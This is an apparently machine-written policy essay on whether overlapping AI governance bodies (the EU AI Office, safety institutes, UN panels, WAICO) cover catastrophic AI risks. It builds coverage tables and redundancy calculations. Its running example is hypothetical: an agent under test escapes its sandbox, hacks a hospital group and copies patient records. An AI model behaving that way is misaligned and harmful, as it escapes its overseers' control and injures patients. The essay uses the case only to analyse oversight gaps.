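# Redundancy and overlap as protection against gaps in polycentric AI regimes

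## The claim that overlapping bodies prevent gaps

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, inspections and agreements through which governments and other organisations try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many organisations take part, and none has authority over the rest. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen of the most prominent laws, declarations and institutions, including the European Union's AI Act, the network of national AI safety institutes (government units that test advanced models) and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They built on earlier work by Geith and others, who inventoried more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only a weak division of labour by function.

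People who study polycentric regimes disagree about whether overlap makes them safer. Some argue that overlapping bodies leave fewer gaps than a single authority would, because if one body overlooks a danger, another is likely to notice it. Others argue that each body assumes the others are handling the danger and so does less than it would have done alone. A gap here means a risk, or a step in handling a risk, that no body actually deals with, regardless of what their mandates cover. The question matters most for catastrophic risks, such as an AI model giving a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, because there may be no chance to learn from the first failure.

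### Polycentric systems and regime complexes

The word "polycentric" entered the study of government through Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961). They wrote about American metropolitan areas, chiefly Los Angeles, where counties, cities and special districts governed side by side. Reformers of the day considered this disorderly and wanted to merge the units into one metropolitan government, which the article calls "Gargantua". The article proposed treating the metropolis as a polycentric political system instead. A decade later, Ostrom's *Polycentricity* repeated the definition of such a system as one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other.

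Formally independent units form a polycentric system to the extent that they take account of one another by competing, signing contracts, cooperating, or taking disputes to court. Whether they do so must be established case by case, and the 1961 article makes no assumption about whether many governments or one would serve a city better.

Two of its examples bear directly on gaps. Cities around Los Angeles signed mutual-aid agreements for large fires. Nobody could predict where the next one would break out, so every city ran much the same risk and had the same reason to join. Air pollution was harder to address because a city that enforced controls alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage, and each city could excuse its inaction by pointing to its neighbours'. The formal structure was the same in both cases, but each city gained by acting only in the case of fires.

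Ostrom and colleagues defended having many governments mainly on grounds of fit and competition. A small unit suits a playground, a larger one suits smog, and a city that can choose among suppliers of police patrols may get better service. The argument that spare units guard against failure comes from the political scientist Martin Landau, who brought the engineering theory of redundancy into public administration at the end of the 1960s. Elinor Ostrom's field studies of policing, fisheries and irrigation later provided much of the evidence for polycentric government.

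The second idea, the regime complex, comes from international relations. In 2004, Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes, which five institutions helped govern, including the World Trade Organization and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Trade ministries dominated the WTO and environment ministries dominated the convention, and largely the same states ended up with two sets of rules that partly undercut each other. This affected crop researchers, whose gene banks had always been open to all, because the convention gave each state sovereign rights over its plants. Negotiators needed about ten years and a new treaty to settle the conflict between open access and sovereign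 rights for the main food and feed crops. Raustiala and Victor found that such conflicts seldom lasted inside any one institution and instead arose at the "joints" between institutions.

Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, treat the lack of hierarchy as the key feature of a regime complex: when rules or decisions conflict, there is no agreed way to establish which takes precedence. They also hold that institutions can form a regime complex without interacting at all, so long as their claims to authority overlap. From here on, "polycentric regime" means one with several centres of decision that are formally independent but take account of one another. Institutions in a regime complex may not take account of one another, so whether they do should be checked before the complex is called polycentric. The two are easy to confuse because the term is also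 used more loosely. Gadinger and Scholte (2023), in *Polycentrism*, apply it to governing that is diffuse, overlapping and apparently uncoordinated.

National regulators in a network exchange information and good practice, but Alter and Raustiala point out that they generally assert no authority as a group. Anyone who counts the network as a safeguard in addition to its member agencies is counting the same safeguard twice.

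### Duplication, overlap and effective coverage

Redundancy means having more than one body able to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. It can come from duplication, where two bodies have the same job, or from overlap, where two bodies have different jobs that share a part. If two governments each instruct a safety institute to test new models for help with biological weapons, the institutes duplicate each other. A medical regulator that approves AI software for diagnosis overlaps with a data-protection authority that polices the patient records the software uses. Overlap provides a backup only for the shared part. Both bodies have reason to step in if the software leaks records, but only the medical regulator is watching for wrong diagnoses.

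Even where mandates overlap, the backup may be only nominal. A mandate gives a body nominal coverage, but effective coverage also requires information, competence, power and a duty to act. A ministry may have the legal power to suspend a dangerous model but employ nobody who can interpret the test results. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization was an extreme case in June 2026. The action plan announced alongside it lists safety and controllability among its principles, but Guey and colleagues gave the organisation one point out of five for its machinery (charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules, defined membership), while the EU AI Act scored five. The scale leaves out information and competence, so even a high score does not establish effective coverage.

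### The argument that a network withstands failure

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue at length for having many bodies govern AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They were responding to the UN Secretary-General, the founders of OpenAI and others who had called for a central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They consider consolidation premature. They argue that no single government or body would have the capacity for the task, and that bureaucracy and rivalry between states would slow a large central structure. They say a "network of networks" has redundancy, resilience and diversity, and so offers "agility against setbacks or failures at any single point".

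The main example is the G7, the group of large rich democracies. It took up AI in 2016 and passed a study to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, which turned the work into principles in 2019. The G20 then based a declaration on them. In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced models, and the OECD later built a system for companies to report on how they follow it. This is good evidence that these bodies take up each other's ideas. It is weaker evidence for redundancy, which would require a case where one body dropped a task and another picked it up. At each step, a body commissioned or adopted work that was already going well.

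Kerry and colleagues grant that some efforts will duplicate others, but they count this as a benefit because duplication creates natural experiments in which some approaches succeed and others fail. That is reasonable for rules on labelling or transparency, where a poor rule does limited harm and somebody can compare the results, but it applies poorly to a danger that may happen only once.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) credits overlapping jurisdictions with "resilience through redundancy" and cites Elinor Ostrom in support. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also connects the Brookings argument to her work on water and fisheries. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts polycentric structures with rule by a single superintelligent agent and calls them the strongest structural protection against correlated failure. Whether this is true depends on what the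 bodies share. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate bodies fail together. For example, if five agencies all rely on the same developer's test report, an error in it can mislead all five, and adding a sixth agency that relies on the same report doesn't protect against that error.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues instead that coordination has to begin with domestic schemes, bilateral deals and pilots in single sectors, because mistrust between states makes a global agreement unrealistic. This may well be right, but it would be right even if overlap gave no protection. The argument establishes which arrangements are feasible and leaves open whether they would cover the risk.

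### Testing the analogy with the internet

Kerry and colleagues model resilience on the internet, where many paths let traffic get round a broken link. Information travels in small packets, each labelled with its destination, and machines called routers forward them. Routers exchange regular signals with their neighbours. When the signals from one neighbour stop, a router drops the routes that ran through it and sends later packets another way. If a packet goes missing in the meantime, the sending computer receives no acknowledgement and sends it again. The protocol specifies all of this in advance, so nobody has to decide whether a given packet is worth rerouting or resending.

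A neglected risk has none of these advantages. Nothing marks which body is responsible for it, so two bodies can disagree in good faith about whose it is. A body that has missed a danger is as silent as one that has looked and found nothing, so the others cannot tell that it has failed. There may be no other body able to step in, since a standards committee cannot do the work of an inspectorate. And a body that sees the gap and could fill it must still choose to commit staff, money and political capital to doing so.

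The Brookings paper also raises reservations about the comparison. AI governance involves wider questions of public policy than the technical running of a network does, the internet has spread harmful information, and engineers had to add security to it later. None of these reservations addresses the problem of rerouting. The analogy holds up better for information than for action, because having more observers in contact with one another makes it more likely that somebody hears of a danger early. But the redundancy claim also requires somebody to act on that information.

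A law could copy part of the protocol by naming a lead body, which must act first, and a backup body, which must act if the lead has not done so by a set time. The missed deadline would trigger the backup, as the router's missing signal does in the protocol. Bodies that have grown up side by side will not have this arrangement unless somebody designs it.

### The rival claim

Opponents of overlap argue that adding a second body makes the first less diligent. They can argue this and still accept that two diligent bodies are better than one. A sole authority bears all the blame for a missed danger. When two bodies share the task, an investigation takes each of them just as much work, but the blame for a miss is divided and there is a fair chance that the other will investigate. Suppose a sole authority would catch 80% of dangers, while two bodies that rely on each other would catch 50% each.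 If their misses are independent, the two together will miss 25% of dangers, compared with 20% for the sole authority. Several bodies that share responsibility can therefore catch fewer dangers than one body with all of it, even when all are competent and honest.

Two mechanisms could produce gaps even where bodies overlap. In diffusion of responsibility, each party becomes less ready to act when others could act too. In institutional deference, one organisation accepts another's exercise of authority in place of its own. Deference is often sensible, since it saves work and avoids contradictory orders, but it leaves a gap when the other organisation is not in fact acting. The public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England is a well-known reference for this danger.

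Research on international institutions gives some support to the worry that overlapping bodies can leave gaps. Alter and Meunier conclude in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* that having many institutions makes it harder to tell which one is responsible for an issue. They report Judith Kelley's research on election monitors, who competed for visibility and so gathered in capital cities, where the press was, leaving a gap in the countryside despite their numbers. They also cite R. Charli Carpenter's finding that important causes can be neglected because they cross the domains of too many campaigning organisations for any one to make them its own. Lawyers call a similar problem among regulators the "regulatory commons". *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021), a chapter in a volume edited by Sheila Foster and Chrystie Swiney, uses the term for overlapping and mismatched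 jurisdictions that hinder action on a social harm.

The same article by Alter and Meunier also supports the other side. Having several providers brings more resources, offers a way around deadlock in any one institution, and makes a single failure less catastrophic. Alter and Meunier expect the complexity to matter little where the parties agree on the problem and its solution, but a good deal where they do not. Governments disagree about how serious the catastrophic risks of AI are, so by this reasoning the arrangement of bodies affects the result for AI.

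A gap can also arise because no body has a mandate. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that this is true of strategic and military AI. It describes the programmes of NATO and China as opposed security projects, which no set of overlapping institutions governs as a shared problem. If so, an inventory of a hundred bodies overstates the protection against the systems that may matter most. The remedy for such a gap is to create or extend a mandate, but adding one may make things worse where several bodies already have mandates and each is waiting for another to act.

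Imagining that only one of the bodies existed helps to tell the cases apart. If that body would then act, the others were holding it back. If it still would not, it lacks the mandate or the means.

### The questions to answer

Someone who has to judge whether a set of overlapping bodies covers a catastrophic AI risk can take the questions in this order.

1. Which bodies cover the risk at each step, from noticing it to stopping it, and is their coverage nominal or effective?
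2. How much would a second body add if each did its job? The answer depends on common-cause failure, and on whether forced diversity (deliberately making bodies use different methods and information) can reduce it. It also depends on the price in false alarms, meaning action where there was no danger, that people will pay for fewer misses, meaning real dangers on which nobody acts.
3. Are the settings in which the Ostroms studied overlap enough like AI for their evidence to carry over?
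4. Given what each body expects of the others, will it act or leave the work to them?
5. What happened in other fields when regulators shared responsibility?
6. How often do international organisations defer to one another, and does the work still get done when they do?
7. Which bodies acted on the AI incidents and risk reports of 2026?
8. How many bodies should there be, which should lead, and how long should the backup wait?

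## Mapping which bodies cover which AI risks

A coverage table has a row for each body and a column for each step in handling a risk. The steps are noticing the danger, telling those who need to know, assessing it, ordering a remedy, and enforcing the order if the company ignores it. Each cell records what the body can do at that step, and whether it has legal authority to do it or needs a company or government to cooperate.

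Filling in the table for one specific event helps, because it is hard to tell from the words "AI safety" in a mandate what a body could do in a given case. Suppose a company in the United States is testing an unreleased AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) in a sealed-off environment. The agent finds a flaw in the seal, reaches the open internet, breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Germany and copies patient records. In a second version, the hospitals are in Indonesia and everything else is the same, which changes several rows of the table.

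*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) used a similar table to examine what international bodies might do about advanced AI. The table matched eight functions to objectives such as spreading useful technology and harmonising regulation. Some of the functions concerned research and diffusion, and the rest concerned rulemaking and enforcement. Existing institutions performed only a few of the eight.

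A step is about as well covered as the best body in its column makes it, and the risk as a whole is only as well covered as its weakest step. If c(b, s) stands for how well body b can do step s, then

coverage = the minimum over steps s of [the maximum over bodies b of c(b, s)].

Ten advisory bodies that can assess an incident therefore do not make up for an empty enforcement column. The formula excludes the benefit of adding a second capable body to a column that already has one, which must be calculated separately. It also holds only if information passes from each step to the next. If only a British institute notices the escape and only the EU can order a remedy, the remedy depends on the institute telling the EU.

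### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the only AI body considered here that can compel a developer to do anything. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay.

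Floridi, a philosopher of technology at Yale, credits the Act with binding obligations, designated authorities and material penalties in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. He adds that its enforcement record is still uncertain and that it protects only one region against global risks.

The AI Office's powers are also less certain over an escaped agent than over a released model, where they are strong. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended this agent to leave the laboratory. Whether the exemption applies is therefore unsettled. The company could argue that the whole episode was exempt research. The Commission could reply that the model is a version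 of one already on sale in Europe, or that an exemption for testing does not cover what happens inside a hospital's network.

The duty to report also has a threshold. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Copying patient records probably qualifies under the last of these, but a break-in that copied nothing might not qualify. The problem extends beyond the EU. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts who asked for shared definitions of incidents, including a line between near misses and failures. Without a shared definition, two bodies can both have a duty to report "incidents" and disagree about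 whether one has occurred.

### The testing institutes and their network

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models. Both employ people who could work out what the agent did and how it got out, but neither is a regulator. They test models by agreement with developers, so developers have a large say in what the institutes see, and the institutes cannot order them to change anything.

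The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which can restrict the supply of a model abroad, but it does so through a bureau separate from the US institute. The institute's row therefore stays empty under "order a remedy". An analyst would have to ask the people involved whether the institute's findings would reach the bureau in time.

An international network links these institutes with their counterparts elsewhere. Of the fifteen instruments and institutions that Guey and colleagues coded in June 2026, the network had the narrowest membership, and it scored three out of five for formal machinery. Its members can compare methods and run joint tests, but in the table the network gets credit only for passing on information.

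### International forums and the Council of Europe treaty

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Floridi rates the panel fairly well for bringing together knowledge from different fields. But its mandate is advisory and it cannot compel disclosure, so it would probably learn of the escape from published sources. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, and its main advantage here is that it includes the United States, Germany and Indonesia. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues more generally that international institutions get their influence from coordination and legitimacy and lack the means to enforce.

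The G7's code of conduct for developers, known as the Hiroshima process, works largely through the OECD's reporting framework, in which companies voluntarily report how they identify and manage risks. The OECD also keeps a policy database covering more than 80 countries, a catalogue of standards and testing tools, and a monitor that collects AI incidents from the press. These resources are useful for comparing companies and governments over a year, but they are of little use on the day an agent escapes, because the company reports describe general practice and don't alert anyone to a specific incident, and the monitor only picks up events journalists have already found.

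The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty binding on the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, with a wider membership. Like the AI Act, the convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, but its exemption does not apply where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That wording fits the stolen patient records quite well. However, the convention leaves enforcement to each state and gives no international body power over a company.

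In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU itself join the convention (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU plans to meet its obligations under the convention mainly through the AI Act. In the German version of the example, the convention and the Act therefore look like two safeguards but rely on much the same enforcer.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization since June 2026

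China's proposed organisation, WAICO, has progressed since Guey and colleagues coded it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Eight more soon followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who counted 38 founding members, said China was the first to ratify, and described the organisation as still being set up.

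Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives that date for both the decree and the agreement, so it is unclear when, or whether, the agreement came into force for all parties. As of December 2026, WAICO has a treaty and a list of members but is not yet a working organisation.

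The organisation would now score higher than the one point out of five it received in June. It has a charter and a defined membership, and the agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities for its work: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching technology suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. The organisation also says it wants to reduce risks, but none of the three priorities involves monitoring or responding to incidents. The Council can set up working groups, so the organisation could add this later.

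Guey and colleagues predicted that the organisation's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would set no political test for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The first list of members matches these predictions. Any state may join, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, of the 37 countries listed, also belong to the Global Partnership. No G7 or EU country had signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

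In the Indonesian version of the example, neither group could bring together the victim's government and the developer's government, because of the two groups, Indonesia belongs only to WAICO and the United States only to the G7. The Business Times also mentions a dialogue on AI between China and the United States, announced on 26 September 2026. Those two countries might use it to warn each other, but it doesn't include Indonesia.

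### The table as of December 2026

In the table below, "by law" means that a body has a legal power or duty at that step, and "by consent" means that the body depends on a company or government choosing to cooperate. "General" means that the body works on AI risks broadly but would not deal with a particular incident. The AI Office's entries apply to a released model, but the research exemption puts all of them in doubt for an agent under test.

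| Body | Notice | Tell others | Assess | Order a remedy | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By law, from the developer's report | By law, within the EU | By law | By law, for the EU market | By law, with fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | By consent | By consent | By consent | None | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By consent | By consent | By consent | None | None |
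| International network of institutes | Through members | By consent | Through members | None | None |
| UN scientific panel | General | General | General | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | By consent | None | None | None |
| OECD | From the press | General | General | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | None | General, through the OECD | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Through member states | Through member states | Through member states | Through member states | Through member states |
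| WAICO | None yet | None yet | None yet | None | None |
| Police and cybersecurity agency of the victim's country | By law, if the hospital notices | By consent | By law, for the break-in | By law, at home only | By law, at home only |

Lists of AI institutions leave out the last row, but it may matter more in this example than most of the others. The hospital will probably call the police or the national cybersecurity agency first, and a German hospital must report a breach of patient records to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. The Council of Europe's older convention on cybercrime gives its members 24-hour contact points.

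These bodies see a break-in but may not know that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer sees that an agent got out but may not know where it went. Someone has to combine this information, and no body in the table has the job of doing so across borders. The cybercrime convention also concerns people who enter a system intentionally, so it fits badly when no person meant to enter.

### What the mapping studies measure

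Researchers have mapped these institutions mostly to understand how the field is organised. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set the agenda by separating describing and explaining the arrangement from judging it. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* then proposed four dimensions for describing it, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how much they connect or overlap (density) and whether any of them ranks above the rest (hierarchy). Its dataset tracks international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), a handbook chapter, maps the field along similar dimensions and compares it with other cross-border issues.

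Someone who favours overlap could read the weak division of labour in the 2025 inventory by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg as healthy redundancy. It could equally mean that many bodies take on easy tasks, such as publishing principles, while no one does the more demanding ones. Counting institutions can't show which reading is right. The inventory would also need to record which tasks each body performs.

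Tanner and colleagues describe a different set of tools, from a draft report called *Decoding AI Governance*. One sorts instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and the number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. Another plots them by theme, such as transparency or safety. The last traces "anchors", the instruments that others build on, and "hooks", the instruments that build on them. For example, the OECD's reporting framework hooks onto the EU AI Act's transparency obligations. Such links help a company that has to comply with several sets of rules. However, they only connect documents, and two closely linked documents can belong to offices that have never been in contact.

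The people who discussed these tools asked for maps that are kept up to date, because a body's role may differ from its official function and can change. Their example was a safety institute that moves from scanning for future risks towards enforcement. WAICO was coded as a proposal but became a signed treaty within weeks, so every coverage table should include a date.

Guey and colleagues chose their fifteen cases to represent four blocs: the Western and like-minded bodies, the universal ones, the regional strategies of the Global South, and the group that China leads. They coded how each case admits members, how much formal machinery it has, and what it emphasises. For the last of these they used an index,

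orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

in which each term is 0, 0.5 or 1. The EU AI Act came out at −2, the UN bodies at 0 and WAICO at +2. The coders read public documents and did not test whether other people would assign the same scores. The index is about priorities in any case, and a body can put safety first in its founding text without being able to stop anything.

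The scores for membership and machinery are more useful for judging coverage. Each case is scored for breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The four cases open to every state score between one and three out of five for machinery. The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, the OECD principles and the Global Partnership are the only cases that score four or five, and none of them scores above 0.5 for breadth. So the bodies that include both the victim's country and the developer's tend to have the least machinery for acting.

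A 2026 comparison of 21 governance instruments came closer to measuring coverage. It included laws, declarations and companies' own safety policies, and one person scored each against 29 kinds of risk. A text got 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score across all 609 pairings was 0.64. When the scores were grouped into eight broad areas of risk, 58% were 0 and only 2% were 3. Nearly all the 3s came from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. On security and conflict, the AI developer Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the AI Act scored 0.5, although compliance with the company's policy is voluntary.

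The average may understate coverage, because one working instrument is enough to cover a risk. The best score for each risk is therefore a better guide than the mean. Some risks are poorly covered even by that measure. Coordination in an international crisis scored close to zero across all 21 instruments, and the escaped agent would test that coordination first.

### Floridi's test for declarations

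Several rows of the table rest on declarations and principles that bind nobody. Floridi divides such "soft law" into iterative and substitutive kinds. Iterative soft law leads by stages to binding rules, and substitutive soft law takes their place. Four indicators help to tell which kind a text is while governments are still drafting it:

1. It has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
2. It presents itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
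3. It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
4. It sets up some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

A text with none of the four is almost certainly substitutive. A text with all four may still lead nowhere if governments lose interest.

Floridi uses this test to class the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) as substitutive, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD principles are a partial exception, because the OECD reviews how its members apply them and the AI Act's legislative history refers to them. Classing UNESCO's recommendation as substitutive seems too harsh, since it has a section on monitoring and evaluation. The G7 code also does better than the summit declarations, because it addresses developers of advanced models and the OECD framework lets them report, but it has no timetable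 for becoming law. WAICO's agreement is a binding treaty that creates an organisation and puts no duties on developers, so the indicators are best applied when its Council adopts its first rules.

Floridi's larger criticism is that the growing number of declarations creates an illusion of protection. Politicians and the public see summits and panels and reasonably assume that someone is dealing with the problem, which reduces the pressure for real regulation. Specialists know better, but they spend their limited time drafting principles, and governments can answer demands for binding rules by pointing to that work. If this is right, a body that covers none of the mapped risks does harm, because people count it as protection without checking what it covers.

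The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Floridi cites two cases as coming from places that had formally adopted AI ethics principles: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method to calculate welfare debts, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020. But Robodebt began in 2016, and Australia published its principles in November 2019, the month the government gave up the method, so they can't have made anyone complacent at the start. Better evidence would be cases in which a government rejected a binding rule and cited an existing declaration as its reason.

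Soft law has led to binding rules before. Decades of non-binding frameworks preceded and shaped the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The AI Act drew on principles from an expert group appointed by the Commission and from AI4People, an earlier initiative led by Floridi. Floridi accepts this but argues that Europe had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, which are mostly missing at the international level.

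The Council of Europe convention counts somewhat against that answer, because it is international and binding and followed the OECD's and UNESCO's non-binding texts. But its duties are general and it leaves enforcement to states, so it is weak evidence that declarations lead to strong rules. Someone filling in a coverage table should give a declaration no credit at any step until it gives somebody a task, and should note beside the row which of the four indicators it meets.

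### Where overlap on paper is one body or none

Under "notice", most of the useful entries depend on the developer. The AI Office relies on the developer's report, and the British and American institutes see what the developer shows them. If the developer doesn't spot the escape, or doesn't disclose it, all three are likely to miss it. The hospital is the only independent source, and it may not recognise what it has found. Several rows therefore provide just two separate chances of noticing, and neither is certain in either version of the example.

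Telling others is well organised inside the EU and largely voluntary outside it. No AI body in the table has a duty to warn Indonesia. The British or American institute could do so as a courtesy if it had the information and its agreement with the developer allowed it to share it.

The overlap is most real in assessment. The AI Office and the two institutes could each examine the agent, and one might catch another's mistake. But all three would probably need the developer's logs, and two would need its permission.

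In the German version, one AI body can order a remedy, though the research exemption may remove that power. In the Indonesian version, no AI body can, unless the same model also threatens people in the EU. The US government could intervene under laws written for other purposes, such as export controls or criminal hacking law.

Enforcement follows the same pattern. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. Indonesia could complain at the Global Dialogue, ask Washington to act, or ban the company's products at home, but a company that did no business there could ignore the ban.

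## Calculating how much a second body adds

The coverage formula gives the same result whether a step has one capable body or two. But two bodies that can both notice a danger should do better than one, and engineers have long calculated by how much. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to establish whether the two bodies would miss the same dangers, which changes the answer almost tenfold in the worked example below. The calculations assume that each body works as hard as it would alone, and they leave out false alarms.

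### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which might fail. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that reached print in 1956, asked how such a machine could still give reliable answers. His basic method was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each machine is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

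3p² − 2p³.

Three machines that are each wrong 20% of the time therefore give a wrong majority 10.4% of the time.

The part that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann noted that a system can't be more reliable than its last part. If the vote-counter errs 8% of the time, the error of a long computation settles at about 10%, however good the original data. If it errs more than one time in six, the answer eventually becomes no better than chance, even with repeated voting. Von Neumann escaped this limit by carrying every message on a large bundle of lines, so that no single part came last. But he considered bundles of up to about 20,000 lines, and that much redundancy isn't practical with regulators. Where many advisory bodies report to one enforcer, the system still can't be more reliable than the enforcer.

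A majority vote suits a computer, which has to choose between two answers. Noticing a danger is different, because one body that notices may be enough. In that case the group fails only if every member fails, and for n independent bodies the probability is

pⁿ.

With p at 20%, one body misses 20% of dangers, two together miss 4%, three miss 0.8% and four miss 0.16%. Each extra body divides the remaining misses by five, but the absolute gain shrinks quickly. Out of every 100 dangers, the second body catches 16 that the first misses, and the third catches about three more.

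Landau relied on this arithmetic in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), which opens with an emergency landing. The pilot later told Landau that other features of the aircraft had let him compensate for a problem with the rudder. Government reformers at the time wanted to remove every duplicate, but Landau thought duplication made the system safe and was only a modest burden to keep. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

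He had a second argument, which pⁿ does not capture. In another passage, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argues that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors. The blog, which covers American defence procurement, gives rocket launches as an example. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it took a second supplier, SpaceX, to show that one could cost less than $100 million. A second AI testing institute could be useful in the same way, since a disagreement between the two would show that at least one had made a mistake.

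### Bendor's test on public transport

Political scientist Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's idea on public transport in three American metropolitan areas and published the results in a 1985 book. An earlier version appeared as a volume of the research project *Redundancy in Public Transit*. He expected rival planners to search harder for alternatives, and overlapping operators to provide a more reliable service together.

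In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rapid-rail district served some of the same passengers. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two were almost completely independent, one's failures did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone, as pⁿ predicts.

Washington had a single agency for buses and trains, and it performed more reliably than Bendor had expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. But its managers concentrated on finishing the railway and for several years neglected the old bus system and its riders. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

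In the Minneapolis–St Paul planning case, two regional agencies promoted rival designs for a transit system, which drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to think. Nobody had envisaged the final design at the start. The rivalry also became too personal, and Bendor suggested due process rules to contain this.

Three cities are too few to separate the effect of redundancy from that of their other differences, and the Washington result suggests that one well-designed body can do without a backup for some purposes. The Bay Area case is still good evidence that two public agencies can fail independently. But its passengers knew when the buses stopped running, and those who could take the train did so without waiting for an official to arrange it, whereas nobody gets such a signal when regulators miss an AI danger.

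The independence also had limits. Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, counted some 35 organisations providing transport in the Bay Area. They had different local funding sources, such as property taxes, sales taxes and bridge tolls, but all depended on state and federal aid. They were well protected against one another's strikes but much less protected against a cut in that aid.

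An earthquake in 1989 tested the network harder by closing the Bay Bridge. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* reports that drivers used other bridges and that many commuters took the railway tunnel under the bay, which had a great deal of unused capacity. Before the earthquake, an efficiency reviewer might well have called that capacity waste. By contrast, *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes how the carmaker Chrysler stopped keeping a stock of parts at its plants to save money. A strike soon afterwards idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. A backup body in AI governance likewise needs staff who are not fully occupied with their own work, or it will have nobody to send when the lead body fails.

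### A chain of three steps

The calculation needs only three steps, all of which must succeed: noticing the danger, assessing it and acting on it. Suppose that a body completes each step 80% of the time. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the reliability of AI regulators in this way, but it shows where a second body is most useful.

If one body working alone must complete three steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it completes all three 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a second, independent body at one step raises that step's reliability to 96%, because both bodies fail together only 4% of the time.

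| Arrangement | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One body does all three steps | 0.8³ | 51% |
| A second body also notices, and tells the first | 0.96 × 0.8² | 61% |
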